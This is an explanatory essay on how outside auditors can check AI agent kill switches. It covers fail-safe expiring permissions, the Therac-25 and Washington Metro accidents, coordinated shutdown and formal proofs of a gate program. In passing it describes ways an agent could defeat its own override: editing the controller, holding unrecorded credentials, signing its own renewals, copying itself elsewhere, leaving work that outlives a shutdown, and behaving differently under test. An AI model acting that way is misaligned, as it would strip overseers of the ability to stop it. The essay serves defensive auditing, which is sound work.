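# External auditing of safety overrides in AI systems

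## What a safety override is and what an auditor has to establish

A safety override is a function that forces a system into a safe state regardless of what the system is doing. Railways, reactors, chemical plants and factory machines have them, and engineers in those industries have written detailed standards for designing, testing and certifying them. AI systems need them too. An AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by running code and calling other services with little supervision, can do harm before anyone has worked out what it is doing, so somebody must be able to stop it. In an external audit of the override, people outside the company try to establish that it would work.

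The most familiar override keeps a machine from running while its guard is open. A metal press has a hinged cover over its moving parts, and a switch on the cover sits in the circuit that controls the motor. Opening the cover stops the motor, and the start button does nothing until the cover is closed. Engineers call the switch an interlock. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for these devices, defines an interlock as a device that prevents hazardous machine functions under specified conditions, "generally as long as a guard is not closed". Together with the machine's controls, the guard has to prevent the machine from starting until the guard is shut, and trigger a stop command if someone opens it while the machine is running.

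Process engineers use separate words for blocking and stopping. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), an interlock blocks a control action that might start a hazard and releases by itself once the condition clears. A trip detects that the plant has left its safe limits and returns it to a safe state. HSE says a trip should stay tripped until someone resets it, unless the designer can justify otherwise.

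For an AI example, suppose a company runs an agent on a cluster of servers. The agent writes and runs code, holds credentials for the company's databases and can reach the internet. The company has installed a stop controller alongside it with two channels, either of which should be enough on its own. A channel is one complete path from detecting the trouble to reaching the safe state. Channel A revokes the agent's credentials and closes its network access, so the agent can still compute but cannot affect anything beyond its own servers. Channel B cuts the power to those servers, so the agent cannot compute at all.

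### Demands, safe states and ways to fail

The safe state is the condition into which the override must bring the system. For the press, it is standstill. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* quotes a note from IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety equipment, which says that in some situations a safe state exists only so long as someone or something keeps controlling the equipment. The same holds for AI. Switching off an agent that drafts reports is safe, but switching off one that regulates the cooling of a building full of servers creates a new hazard, so the safe state there is a handover to a simpler controller. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes this arrangement, in which a back-up built with non-AI techniques takes over from the learned component. The back-up may do the job less well, or it may be a "null action",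 which means doing nothing. An auditor needs the safe state in writing before examining anything else, since every later finding refers to it.

A demand is an occasion on which the override has to act. In Rausand's wording, the system must respond to a *predefined* demand, which is easier to define for the press than for the cluster because a guard is either open or shut. A person's order to stop the agent is about as clear, but "the agent has gone beyond its task" is not. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that control always needs either limits defined in advance or a human judgement on the spot. Where nobody can write the limits down, a person has to detect the demand. HSE counts that person as part of the safety system, and typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten.

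HSE also counts everything else the function needs, including utilities, so the override usually includes much more than the component labelled as the override. Channel A includes the company's identity service (the software that issues and cancels credentials), and channel B includes whatever carries the command to the power switches.

An emergency stop should rarely be needed. HSE classes a function that has to act no more than once a year as "low demand", and the stop controller would presumably fall into that class. Months of normal running therefore give almost no evidence about whether it works. A dangerous failure is one that would keep the override from acting when needed. The worst kind stays hidden, and engineers call it a dangerous undetected failure. Bell, a former chair of the international working group on functional safety, gives the example of a failed input card in an emergency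 shutdown system. The plant runs as before, and the fault can go unnoticed until a shutdown is needed.

An override can also act when it isn't needed, which is called a spurious trip. Bell notes that making a system safer often means more spurious trips. If either of two channels can stop the agent, the override can still work when one channel fails, but a false alarm on either one halts the work. Spurious trips can in turn make the system less safe, because a company that loses a day of computation to every false alarm has a reason to make the trigger less sensitive or bypass the channel.

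In machine safety, ISO's term for the bypass is "defeat", a reasonably foreseeable act that makes an interlock inoperative or gets round it, using screws, coins, adhesive tape or whatever else is to hand. The standard addresses defeat by people around the machine. A press cannot disable its own interlock, but an agent with administrator rights on the cluster might be able to edit the stop controller's settings or create a second set of credentials that channel A has no record of. The list of those who might defeat the override therefore has to include the system it is meant to stop, and the machine standards offer little help with that.

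Faults also differ in origin. Random hardware faults, such as a sticking relay or an ageing power supply, come from wear and stress. Systematic faults are mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or operation. They cause a failure whenever their conditions occur, and only a change to the design or the procedure removes them. Replacing a stuck relay fixes the problem, but reinstalling faulty software leaves the fault in place. Channel A is mostly software, so its dangerous faults will be mostly systematic. For example, if the revocation routine overlooks one type of credential, it will overlook that type every time.

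HSE's *Out of control* (2003) gives some evidence on which mistakes matter most, from an analysis of incidents in which control systems went wrong. According to FMLink's summary of the booklet, *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause of the 34 incidents was inadequate specification in 44%, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation in 6%. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, although HSE maintained in the 2003 edition that the findings still held. If they hold for AI at all, an auditor who only checks the stop controller against its specification will miss the largest group of faults, because those are in the specification.

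### Where the override sits

People like to say of an override that the system "cannot disobey" it. How much the phrase promises depends on where the override sits.

The stop controller is conventional software and hardware outside the model. Here "cannot disobey" means that the stop doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Channel B opens a switch, and nothing the agent computes affects whether current flows. This is a claim about the design of the whole system. It holds only if the agent can act solely through things the controller governs and has no way to influence the controller. A copy of the agent running on a rented server elsewhere would make this claim false even if both channels worked perfectly. Manheim and Homewood argue generally that an external constraint should be judged together with the system it constrains. An auditor cannot establish that the agent will stop by testing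 the stop controller alone.

An override can also sit in a separate learned component, usually a classifier. This is a second model that reads the agent's inputs or outputs and flags what it recognises as dangerous. The response to a flag may be entirely conventional, such as channel A revoking the agent's credentials, and the agent cannot disobey it. But whether a flag is raised depends on what the agent has written and on whether the classifier recognises it, so the weak point is now detection. The auditor therefore has to establish how often the classifier misses dangerous material, and which kinds it misses.

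Sometimes there is no good alternative to a learned guard. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the case of a self-driving car, where a guard that checks for other vehicles needs machine learning to perceive them. They propose stacking guards, so that a simpler or different system monitors each learned one and the last guard is conventionally engineered. In the agent example, a fixed limit on how much data the agent may send out could back up a classifier that reads the content.

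In the remaining placement, the override exists only in the model's own training. The company has trained the agent to halt when someone tells it to, and no separate mechanism enforces this. "Cannot disobey" is then the wrong phrase, because the agent can still carry on. The company can claim only that it *will not*, which is a claim about the model's disposition, meaning how it would behave across all the situations it may meet, most of which nobody has tried. Good behaviour under test is weak evidence for this, especially if the model can behave differently when it detects a test. A disposition is also easy to remove. Manheim and Homewood count training and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request) as real controls, and they describe a user who fine-tunes the safety behaviour away as circumventing a control, which is different from never having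 had one. That distinction is fair, but for an auditor it still means that the override can disappear while all the equipment around the model stays the same.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, makes part of this distinction. It treats AI inside a safety function separately from non-AI safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. A trained-in override fits neither category well, because the same model is both the safety function and the hazard it guards against.

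Bloomfield and Rushby would place very little trust in the model's own training. Conventional assurance of critical systems depends on a thorough understanding of how the components work inside, which they consider infeasible at present for machine learning, so they rely mainly on guards outside the model. They also allow that seeking assurance for the model itself has merit when people do it well, and they place real systems on a spectrum according to how much the safety argument relies on the AI's own conduct. A company may well use all three placements at once, which is sensible engineering, but the auditor has to establish separately how much each contributes to safety, because an agent's good behavior is no evidence that channel B works.

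### What an outsider has to establish

An auditor naturally starts with the developer's own account, because the developer knows the system better than an outsider does and will normally have tested the override and written up the results. In safety engineering, this account takes the form of an assurance case, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as an organised set of claims, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two.

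Outsiders still have reasons to want more than the developer's word, even when the developer acts in good faith. Customers and regulators cannot assess evidence they cannot see. Engineers who left something out of the specification are likely to leave it out of the tests as well. The company also pays for all the testing and for every unnecessary activation of the override, while other people bear part of the harm when the override fails to activate.

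The older industries decided long ago that outsiders should do some of the checking. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes IEC 61508, leaves certification of compliance with its standards to independent bodies. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of the part on definitions, adds terms for levels of independence and for artificial intelligence. The draft of the first part adds requirements on how independent assurance work has to be. According to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the finished edition is due in early 2027. Rausand lists auditability among the properties of a protective layer, meaning that its designers should make regular validation easy. On that view, an override that no outsider can examine has a design defect. The law partly determines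 whether outsiders get the access they need.

An auditor of the company's stop controller must establish five claims. These claims best suit an external override. Some have no clear meaning for an override trained into the model, because it has no cable that could break and no second channel.

1. Faults of the override lead to the safe state. If the stop controller crashes, or someone cuts the cable to the power switches, the agent stops. The design does not leave it running unguarded.

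2. The override's logic is correct. The controller issues the right commands for every combination of inputs it can receive, including a stop order that arrives while it is restarting. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this kind of question into parts: whether the specification meets the requirements, whether the implementation matches the specification, and whether anything extra in the implementation can do harm.

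3. The override still works today. Channel A may have passed every test in March and failed silently in June, when the company moved to a new identity service. Only a fresh exercise of the real equipment would reveal it.

4. One cause cannot disable all channels. A and B look very different, but both take their orders from one stop controller, and they may share a network, an administrator's password or a software update. Rausand's condition for calling two protective layers independent is strict: someone must demonstrate that no potential for common-cause failure exists between them.

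5. The thing examined is the thing running. The auditor read one version of the controller's code, and the cluster may have loaded another. The agent may also have moved to servers whose power channel B does not control. In either case the evidence for the other four claims, however good, concerns a system that is no longer in use.

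## Fail-safe design: making faults in the override stop the system

An auditor first has to establish that faults in the override lead to the safe state. Engineers usually ensure this by letting the machine run only while it receives a signal permitting it to run. A broken wire or a flat battery cuts off the signal, which stops the machine without anyone having to notice the fault. An override that instead sends a signal to stop the machine needs all its parts to be working when the stop is needed.

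In the early 1870s the American engineer William Robinson installed an automatic railway signal at Ludlow, Pennsylvania, that drew no current while the line was clear. A broken wire also meant no current, so the signal could show a clear line with a train standing on it. In 1872 Robinson replaced it with a circuit in which current flows until a train interrupts it. US federal rules still require every control circuit that affects the safety of train operation to follow this "closed circuit principle", which *49 C.F.R. § 236.786 Principle, closed circuit* defines as a design with a normally energised circuit whose interruption makes the controlled function "assume its most restrictive condition".

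### Three devices and their faults

A railway divides its line into sections and needs to detect whether each one is empty. In a simple track circuit, a battery at one end of the section feeds a small current into one rail. The current passes through a relay at the far end, a switch held up by an electromagnet, and returns through the other rail. While the current flows, the switch stays up and the signal can show green. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, and the current flows through them instead of the relay. The switch then drops and the signal turns red. A flat battery, a snapped wire or a broken rail also stops current from reaching the relay, so these faults turn the signal red too.

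Some faults make a track appear clear when a train is on it. Rust, sand or dead leaves can insulate the wheels from the rails, so the train doesn't divert the current. A relay can also jam in the raised position, as one did when a metal washer slipped and held its contacts up. Railway engineers call these wrong-side failures. Engineers cannot rule out such failures, so they try to make them rare, for example by using contact materials that are unlikely to weld together.

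A spring-return valve on a fuel line applies the same idea. Compressed air pushes a piston that holds the valve open against a strong spring, and a small electric valve admits the air while it has current. If the wire breaks or the power fails, the electric valve returns to its resting position and vents the air, and the spring shuts off the fuel. Losing the air supply has the same result. But a valve that has seized after years in one position will stay open despite the spring, and nobody can tell during normal operation. The designer also has to choose the safe position for each valve, since a fuel valve should close when it loses its air but a valve on a cooling-water line should usually open.

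A spring doesn't protect against hung software, because a hung computer can leave its outputs as they were, including the output that permits the machine to run. Engineers guard against this with a watchdog timer, which runs in hardware separate from the program and counts down from perhaps one second. The program has to reset the timer before it reaches zero. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and the watchdog cuts the output.

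A background routine that resets the watchdog's counter automatically may keep doing so after the main program has frozen. The usual remedy is to reset the counter only at the end of a full cycle, once the program has confirmed that each of its tasks has run. An auditor should also check what the watchdog does when the counter runs out. Many watchdogs restart the computer, which is safe only if the program comes back with the machine stopped.

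### The stop controller, designed both ways

An expiring permission does for an AI agent roughly what a watchdog does for a program. Channel A of the stop controller, for example, removes the agent's access to the company's databases through the identity service. One way to build this channel is as a stop command. In that design, the databases accept any credential that the identity service has issued and not revoked, and when someone presses the stop button, the controller sends the identity service a command to revoke the agent's credential.

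In the alternative design, each credential lasts 60 seconds, and the agent gets a new one only if the controller approves the renewal. The controller stops the agent by no longer approving renewals. Each row of the table shows the agent's state five minutes after a single press of the stop button, with one fault present.

| Fault | "Send a stop command" | "Renew every 60 seconds" |
|---|---|---|
| Controller loses power or crashes | Keeps access | Loses access |
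| Controller's software hangs | Keeps access | Loses access |
| Link from controller to identity service breaks | Keeps access | Loses access |
| Identity service stops responding | Keeps access | Loses access |
| Controller's own login to the identity service expires | Keeps access | Loses access |
| Wire from stop button to controller breaks | Keeps access | Keeps access |
| Programming mistake makes the controller ignore the order | Keeps access | Keeps access |
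| Agent holds a permanent credential missing from the controller's records | Keeps access | Keeps access |
| Clock that the databases use to judge expiry stops | Loses access | Keeps access |
| Controller restarts after the stop and has lost the order | Loses access | Keeps access |

Eight of the ten faults leave the agent running under the stop command, and five do under renewal. The ratio means little because the totals depend on which faults the analyst thought of and don't reflect how likely each one is. The rows that change are more informative. Under the stop command, the top five faults are all dangerous undetected failures. Under renewal, the same faults cause the agent to lose access within about a minute, whether or not anyone has pressed the button, and someone investigates.

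Renewal also introduces two faults: the clock can stop, and the controller can lose a stop order when it restarts. The company can remove the restart fault by having the controller start up stopped and wait for a person to release it, as HSE advises for trips. The closed-circuit principle handles a broken button wire, because the button supplies a continuous signal and cutting its wire has the same effect as pressing it. The databases can also refuse any credential without an expiry date. The remaining faults are a mistake in the controller's logic, which formal proof may rule out, and a stopped clock, which a periodic test could find.

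Channel B can be made fail-safe in the same way, using a contactor. This is a power switch that stays closed only while current flows through its coil, and a spring opens it otherwise. If the controller supplies that current, the servers lose power when the controller dies.

An auditor can draw up such a table without any access to the model. For each link between the stop button and the agent, the auditor asks the company's engineers what the next component does if it stops receiving a signal, then disconnects the link on a test cluster to check their answer. Settings chosen for convenience deserve the most suspicion. People who run online services want them to survive an outage, so they often configure a component to keep using its last permission when it cannot reach the issuer. A six-hour grace period on the databases would turn the renewal design back into something close to a stop command,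 and it might appear only as one line in a configuration file.

### The Therac-25: taking the interlocks out

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the history from lawsuits and regulators' files.

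The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because the metal filter that evened out the X-rays absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the machine fired the strong beam with the filter out of place, the patient would receive an enormous dose. Manufacturers had traditionally fitted electromechanical interlocks to ensure that the turntable was in position. The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent protective circuits, and its computer only added convenience to hardware that could work without it. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of these mechanisms and relied more on software checks.

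After the Therac-25 accidents, investigators found related faults in the software of the older Therac-20. Nobody had noticed them because the machine's hardware interlocks had kept them from hurting anyone. The Therac-20's good safety record therefore depended on both its software and its interlocks, and was not evidence that similar software would be safe without them. Likewise, an AI company that runs an agent behind an external override for a year without incident cannot conclude from that record that the agent no longer needs the override.

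AECL's 1983 safety analysis would not have revealed the problem. It was a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures could combine into an accident, and it apparently left out software errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It gave one box, "Computer selects wrong energy", a probability of one in a hundred billion without justification. A table like the one above would likewise not reveal such a problem to an auditor if every row about programming mistakes were missing.

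The remaining hardware in AECL's machine also had a fail-safe fault. Three switches reported the turntable's position to the computer as a three-bit code. When AECL investigated the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, its engineers found that one broken connection could produce an ambiguous code, so a broken wire did not reliably stop the treatment. They corrected this and claimed a safety improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude". Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the accident, in which case the repair fixed a real weakness but not the cause. An independent consultant had recommended a separate device to check the turntable, and the Canadian regulator asked for one in November 1985. AECL did not install it at the time, and four more overdoses followed.

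The changes that AECL announced in 1987 included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent mechanism against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, since it works regardless of the computer's output. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Channel B, for example, opens a physical switch, but a program controls when it does so. An auditor therefore shouldn't take the word "hardware" in a design document as proof that a safeguard is independent of software.

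### Washington Metro: when the signal is false

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The line's track circuits used the closed-circuit principle, but the faulty one failed in a way that the principle does not cover.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes the mechanism. These circuits used a coded audio-frequency signal instead of a plain battery current. A transmitter sent the signal into the rails, and a receiver at the other end of the section checked its strength and coding. If both were right, the receiver energised the relay, indicating that the section was vacant. When a train's wheels diverted the signal, the relay dropped and the control system held back the trains behind.

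Five days before the accident, technicians had replaced a component on one section and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make the circuit work reliably. At the new setting, which was within specification, the transmitter's transistors began to oscillate by themselves. The oscillation reached the receiver through the metal equipment racks instead of the rails, and it resembled a valid signal closely enough to keep the relay energized. From then on, the circuit failed to detect almost every train that crossed it.

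The system sent no speed commands to a train it could not detect, and trains were designed to stop when they received no command. Most still got through the faulty section safely because momentum carried them into the next one, where detection resumed. The train that was struck had entered slowly because of congestion ahead, and it stopped entirely inside the faulty section. The fail-safe response had stopped it on track that the detection system reported as empty. The following train had been holding behind it with a commanded speed of zero, but after 39 seconds the command returned to 55 mph.

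When investigators tested the relay and the replaced component separately, both met their specifications. The false signal came from an interaction between the parts, so an auditor who tested each part alone would have passed them all. The manufacturer had known of other oscillations in its modules and considered them harmless. The NTSB faulted the manufacturer for providing no maintenance plan to detect such signals over the equipment's life, which proof tests can partly do.

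A closed circuit therefore protects against a missing signal but not against a false one. In Washington, electronics produced the false signal by accident, but people have also produced false signals deliberately. In 1995, saboteurs near Palo Verde, Arizona, displaced the rails and wired the separated sections together, so the track circuit stayed closed and the driver of an approaching train got no warning. The risk from an agent that can influence its own override and is inclined to keep working is closer to sabotage than to an electronic fault.

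The databases therefore need to check that a renewal came from the stop controller, as well as whether one arrived. The controller can attach a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and include the expiry time in the signed message so that the agent can't extend its access by replaying an old renewal. But if the key sits on a machine where the agent has administrator rights, the agent can sign its own renewals, and every entry in the right-hand column of the table could become "keeps access".

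### Work that outlives the agent

Unlike a press, a software agent can start other activity that continues after the agent itself is stopped. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, an article on how to test AI agents without letting them do harm outside the test, Qinghua Lu (2026) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, points out that by the time someone stops an agent, it may have delegated work to another agent, scheduled a job for later or launched a program that runs independently. It may also have left saved instructions or changed settings that affect other programs afterwards.

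Stopping the agent can trigger a new action. In Lu's example, a program begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. This reverses the watchdog principle, because losing the signal starts an action. A strictly fail-safe override makes this happen more often, because it stops the agent for every fault, such as a loose cable, as well as for real emergencies, and the waiting program cannot distinguish between them.

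Lu proposes a design pattern called coordinated shutdown. Before anything goes wrong, the environment the agents run in keeps a record of all the work each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and of the permissions it uses. The agents cannot modify this record. When a condition for stopping arises, a shutdown controller looks up the related work, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. It also disables saved instructions and configuration changes that could restart the work. If other agents have already acted on those instructions or changes, their work may have to stop as well.

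Before stopping the agent, the controller must disable any task set to run when the agent's signal disappears. If the agent provides a service that has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over before the shutdown. Afterwards, a separate verifier looks for processes still running, tasks still pending and access still open. When the danger is immediate, Lu would have the verifier do its checks after the shutdown so that they don't delay it. Before restarting the agent, people check its configuration and review any stored state it will reuse.

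Lu reports no trial of this design and names its main weaknesses. If the records are incomplete, the controller cannot identify the affected work and may have to interrupt unrelated tasks too. A shutdown also cannot affect anything that has already left the company's control, such as data sent elsewhere or a change to another organisation's system.

Coordinated shutdown is also hard to reconcile with the fail-safe principle, because a working controller has to carry out the sequence of actions. If the controller has crashed, the sequence never runs. The agent's permission lapses, and the program that was waiting for the agent to go silent starts.

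A reasonable answer is to put everything the agent starts under expiring permissions as well. A delegated task, a scheduled job or a waiting program would then hold a credential that depends on the same renewals as the agent's own. If the controller cannot run the orderly sequence, all the credentials lapse at about the same time, and the waiting program starts up without access to anything. This works only for resources that check the credential. A program with its own internet connection and copy of the data needs no permission from the company, so the company still needs network limits on what the agent may launch.

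An auditor can test this fairly directly. On a test cluster, an agent delegates one task, schedules another and leaves a program running that waits for a signal to stop. The auditor then triggers a normal stop, repeats the exercise with the controller unplugged, and checks each time whether anything is still running an hour later.

### Systems that cannot simply stop

Fail-safe design assumes that stopping is safe, but for some systems it isn't, such as an aircraft in flight or an AI agent that regulates a data center's cooling. The AI Kill Switch Act raises the same concern about critical infrastructure. A fail-safe override on such a system could turn a small fault into an emergency.

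The usual solution is a back-up controller of the kind Mariani describes, which Lu calls a trusted replacement. When the signal is lost and the agent's permission lapses, control of the cooling passes to the back-up. The back-up has to be running and ready at all times, because there may be no working stop controller left to start it. It is then part of the override, so the auditor has to ask the same questions about it. A back-up that gets its temperature readings from the agent, for example, will be useless when the agent fails.

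The objection is also often overstated. A system that cannot stop at once can often stop in stages. For example, a simple thermostat might hold the temperature for ten minutes while the servers shut down, after which there is little left to cool. In other cases, owners say they can't switch a system off when they mean that doing so would be expensive. An auditor can separate these cases by asking what harm would follow a stop, and how soon. If the only harm is lost revenue, the system has a safe stopped state that its owner would rather not use. If stopping would cause real harm within seconds, as with the aircraft, fail-safe wiring is not enough, and safety depends on the reliability of the back-up.

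### False stops and the temptation to bypass

Renewal turned five hidden faults into five false stops, and people who have to work with false stops find ways round them. The Therac-25 is an extreme example. After less serious errors the machine paused, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key, "P" for proceed, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. Pauses were common, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 malfunctions of one type alone on some days.

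In Hamilton, the machine paused after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P", as was standard practice, and kept pressing it until the machine suspended the treatment. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads; a typical single treatment is about 200. The Canadian regulator wanted dose-rate faults to force a full reset, but AECL reduced the number of retries from five to three.

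Washington Metro had a similar problem with alarms. Its control centre received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, and the software automatically deleted minor ones that nobody acknowledged within 60 seconds. The faulty section near Fort Totten had been setting off alarms for five days. The NTSB concluded that the volume would have thoroughly desensitised the controllers and that nobody could have expected them to see the collision coming. According to IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure*, Metro had come to see these alarms as minor issues requiring no action.

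It is better to remove the causes of false stops than to make the override trip less readily, which would make operators' work easier but sacrifice some of the protection. The causes may be few. About 100 of Metro's 3,000 track circuits produced most of the alarms, so a repair programme could have started with those.

With expiring permissions, sending renewal messages more often can prevent many false stops. Suppose that one message in a hundred is lost and each permission lasts 60 seconds. If the controller sends one message a minute, the agent will lose access about 14 times a day. If it sends one every 15 seconds, three in a row must be lost before the permission runs out, which happens about twice a year. The agent still stops within 60 seconds of an order to stop. This calculation assumes that losses are independent, but network faults tend to cause many losses at once, so the real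 number of false stops will be higher.

Operators will still sometimes need to bypass the override, for instance while someone repairs the controller. The company can apply the same principle to the bypass by making it lapse at the end of the shift unless a second person renews it. It can also record every use, and an auditor should read that record along with the log of false stops. If a controller has not tripped in several years, it may be well built, or someone may have quietly changed its timeout from 60 seconds to 60 days.

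## Formal proof that the override's logic is correct

Fail-safe design protects against an override that breaks, but not against one that correctly runs a faulty program. In the comparison of two designs for channel A, the agent kept running under both when a programming mistake made the controller ignore a stop order. Testing can find such mistakes, but it cannot show that none remain, because nobody can try every sequence of events. For a small program, a formal proof can show mathematically that a stated property holds in every state that a model of the program can reach.

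### Three conditions that come before the proof

A proof that the override's logic is correct is of little use if the agent can bypass the override. The US Air Force faced this problem when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would write programs to attack the computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) proposed that one mechanism should check every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user is allowed to do. He called this a reference monitor and set three conditions for the mechanism: nobody can tamper with it, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough to analyse and test completely.

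An auditor may have a flawless proof that the stop controller never lets the agent's traffic through without permission. If the agent can edit the controller, the proof may no longer apply to the program that is running. An agent with a second network connection can get out that way even if the controller decides every case correctly. The third condition makes the proof possible by keeping the controller small, since nobody can completely analyze a very large program.

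Anderson applied the conditions to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called the operating system's supervisor, which mostly ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor itself did not meet the conditions for a checking mechanism either. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and people had already broken into it in several exercises.

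AI agents can find the same gap. An agent without access to a database may be able to get the data through a reporting service that has access, because the service fetches it under its own permissions. Anderson's rule is that any program exempt from the check counts as part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same conditions.

His panel also had little faith in teams hired to break into systems. If a team found a way in, the owners could fix that flaw, but if it found none, they still did not know how secure the system was.

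### A proof for channel A

Suppose the company puts channel A's check in a single gate, a small program on its own machine that passes or blocks everything the agent sends out. Unless someone has ordered a stop, the stop controller sends the gate a signed renewal every 15 seconds, and each renewal makes the agent's permission valid for 60 seconds.

The gate program keeps three variables: whether the permission is valid, how many seconds have passed since the last renewal (counting up to 60), and whether the gate is open. The property to prove is "gate open implies permission valid". It is called an invariant because it must hold at all times. It forbids only one combination, an open gate with an invalid permission.

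The table lists every event that can change the variables.

| Event | What the gate program does | Why the invariant holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start or restart | Sets permission invalid, gate closed, time to 60 | Gate is closed |
| Genuine renewal arrives | Sets permission valid, time to 0; leaves the gate alone | Permission is valid |
| Request to open the gate | Opens it only if the permission is valid | Permission is valid |
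| A second passes, time below 59 | Adds 1 to the time | Neither gate nor permission has changed |
| A second passes, time 59 or 60 | Sets gate closed, permission invalid, time to 60 | Gate is closed |
| Stop order arrives | Sets gate closed, permission invalid, time to 60 | Gate is closed |

The first row shows that the invariant holds when the program starts. The other rows show that no event can lead from a state where it holds to one where it doesn't. The invariant therefore holds after any sequence of events, however long, which completes the proof. With five kinds of event possible at each step, a tester would have to try up to 95 trillion sequences to cover just the first 20 events.

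The invariant doesn't involve time, so a gate program whose permissions never expired would also satisfy it. The auditor needs a second invariant, "permission valid implies that the last renewal came less than 60 seconds ago", and can prove it from the same table. A renewal sets the time since the last renewal to 0, the fourth row never raises it above 59, and the last two rows make the permission invalid. Together, the two invariants mean the gate is never open 60 seconds or more after the last renewal.

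The proof also depends on details that a reader of the code might miss. When the time runs out, the program closes the gate and marks the permission invalid, which the table treats as a single step. If the programmer wrote it as two steps, the program would have to close the gate first. Otherwise there would be a moment with an invalid permission and an open gate, and the proof would fail.

### Adding a maintenance bypass

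Suppose the company adds another event for repairs, in which an engineer turns a key and the gate opens whether or not the permission is valid. The table gets a new row, but nobody can fill in its last column. Just after a restart, the gate is closed and the permission is invalid. Turning the key then opens the gate while the permission is still invalid, which is the forbidden combination. A proof tool would report this short sequence as a counterexample.

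The auditor can see from the failed proof which event breaks the property and from which state. In larger programs, a proof can also fail from a state the program never reaches, and engineers then prove a further invariant to rule that state out. Here the program starts in the state where the proof fails, so the problem is real.

The company could make the key issue an ordinary 60-second renewal instead of forcing the gate open. The original invariant would then hold, and the bypass would lapse unless the engineer kept renewing it. Alternatively, the company could weaken the property to "gate open implies permission valid or key turned". This version can also be proved, but someone has to establish by other means what the agent can do while the key is turned, for example by showing that its servers are off. An auditor should read the property as carefully as the proof, since a company can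 make almost any failed proof succeed by adding exceptions to the property.

A bypass missing from the model is worse, because the proof still succeeds. If an administrator can open the gate from a console, but the table has no row for the console, the proof is correct even though the claim about the real gate is false. The auditor therefore needs to ask whether anything outside the list of events can change the three variables.

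### What engineers have proved

Railway engineers have used this kind of proof on working systems since the 1990s. The driverless Paris Métro line 14 runs on control software that Matra Transport International developed with the B method. In B, engineers write an abstract description of what the software must do, including its invariants, and then refine it in stages until it is detailed enough to translate into program code. At every stage, a tool generates the statements that need proof. It proves most of them automatically, and people prove the rest.

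For line 14, Matra's engineers wrote over 110,000 lines of B, which they translated into 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. Published accounts report no bugs in testing or in service after the proof was complete. Much of this testimony comes from people with an interest in the method. CLEARSY, for instance, sells the main tool for the B method and credits the method with the line's continuing reliability in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024). Matra also ran the software on a special processor that guards against hardware errors, which a proof about the program cannot rule out.

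Proving that software meets its requirements can take less work than writing those requirements in formal terms. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes a railway project with 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,610 statements to prove. People had to guide the proof of only 3.3% of them, which took 4.6 person-months. For New York's Canarsie subway line, the proof took nine person-months, while writing the formal requirements took 28. An auditor can expect a similar balance with an AI override, where the hard part will often be deciding exactly what the override should do.

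The seL4 microkernel is closer to Anderson's reference monitor. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reported that it had 8,700 lines of C, of which the original proof covered 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or roughly 27 lines for each line of verified code. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, though this included a lot of new research and tool-building.

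The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler correctly translated C into machine instructions. The developers have since removed this assumption on some types of processor by also verifying the compiler's output.

Outside researchers have tested whether such a proof prevents errors in practice. The seL4 project quotes researchers who spent about six years of processor time looking for errors in CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof. They found no cases where the version under development in early 2011 produced wrong code, though they found such cases in every other compiler they tested.

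### Checking a proof without trusting its author

An outside auditor can use the company's own proof without having to trust the company. George Necula and Peter Lee developed a method for this in the 1990s, called proof-carrying code. The recipient of a program publishes a safety policy, and the program's author supplies a proof that the program meets it. The recipient then runs a small checker that goes through the proof line by line and compares it with the program. If any step doesn't follow, the recipient rejects the program.

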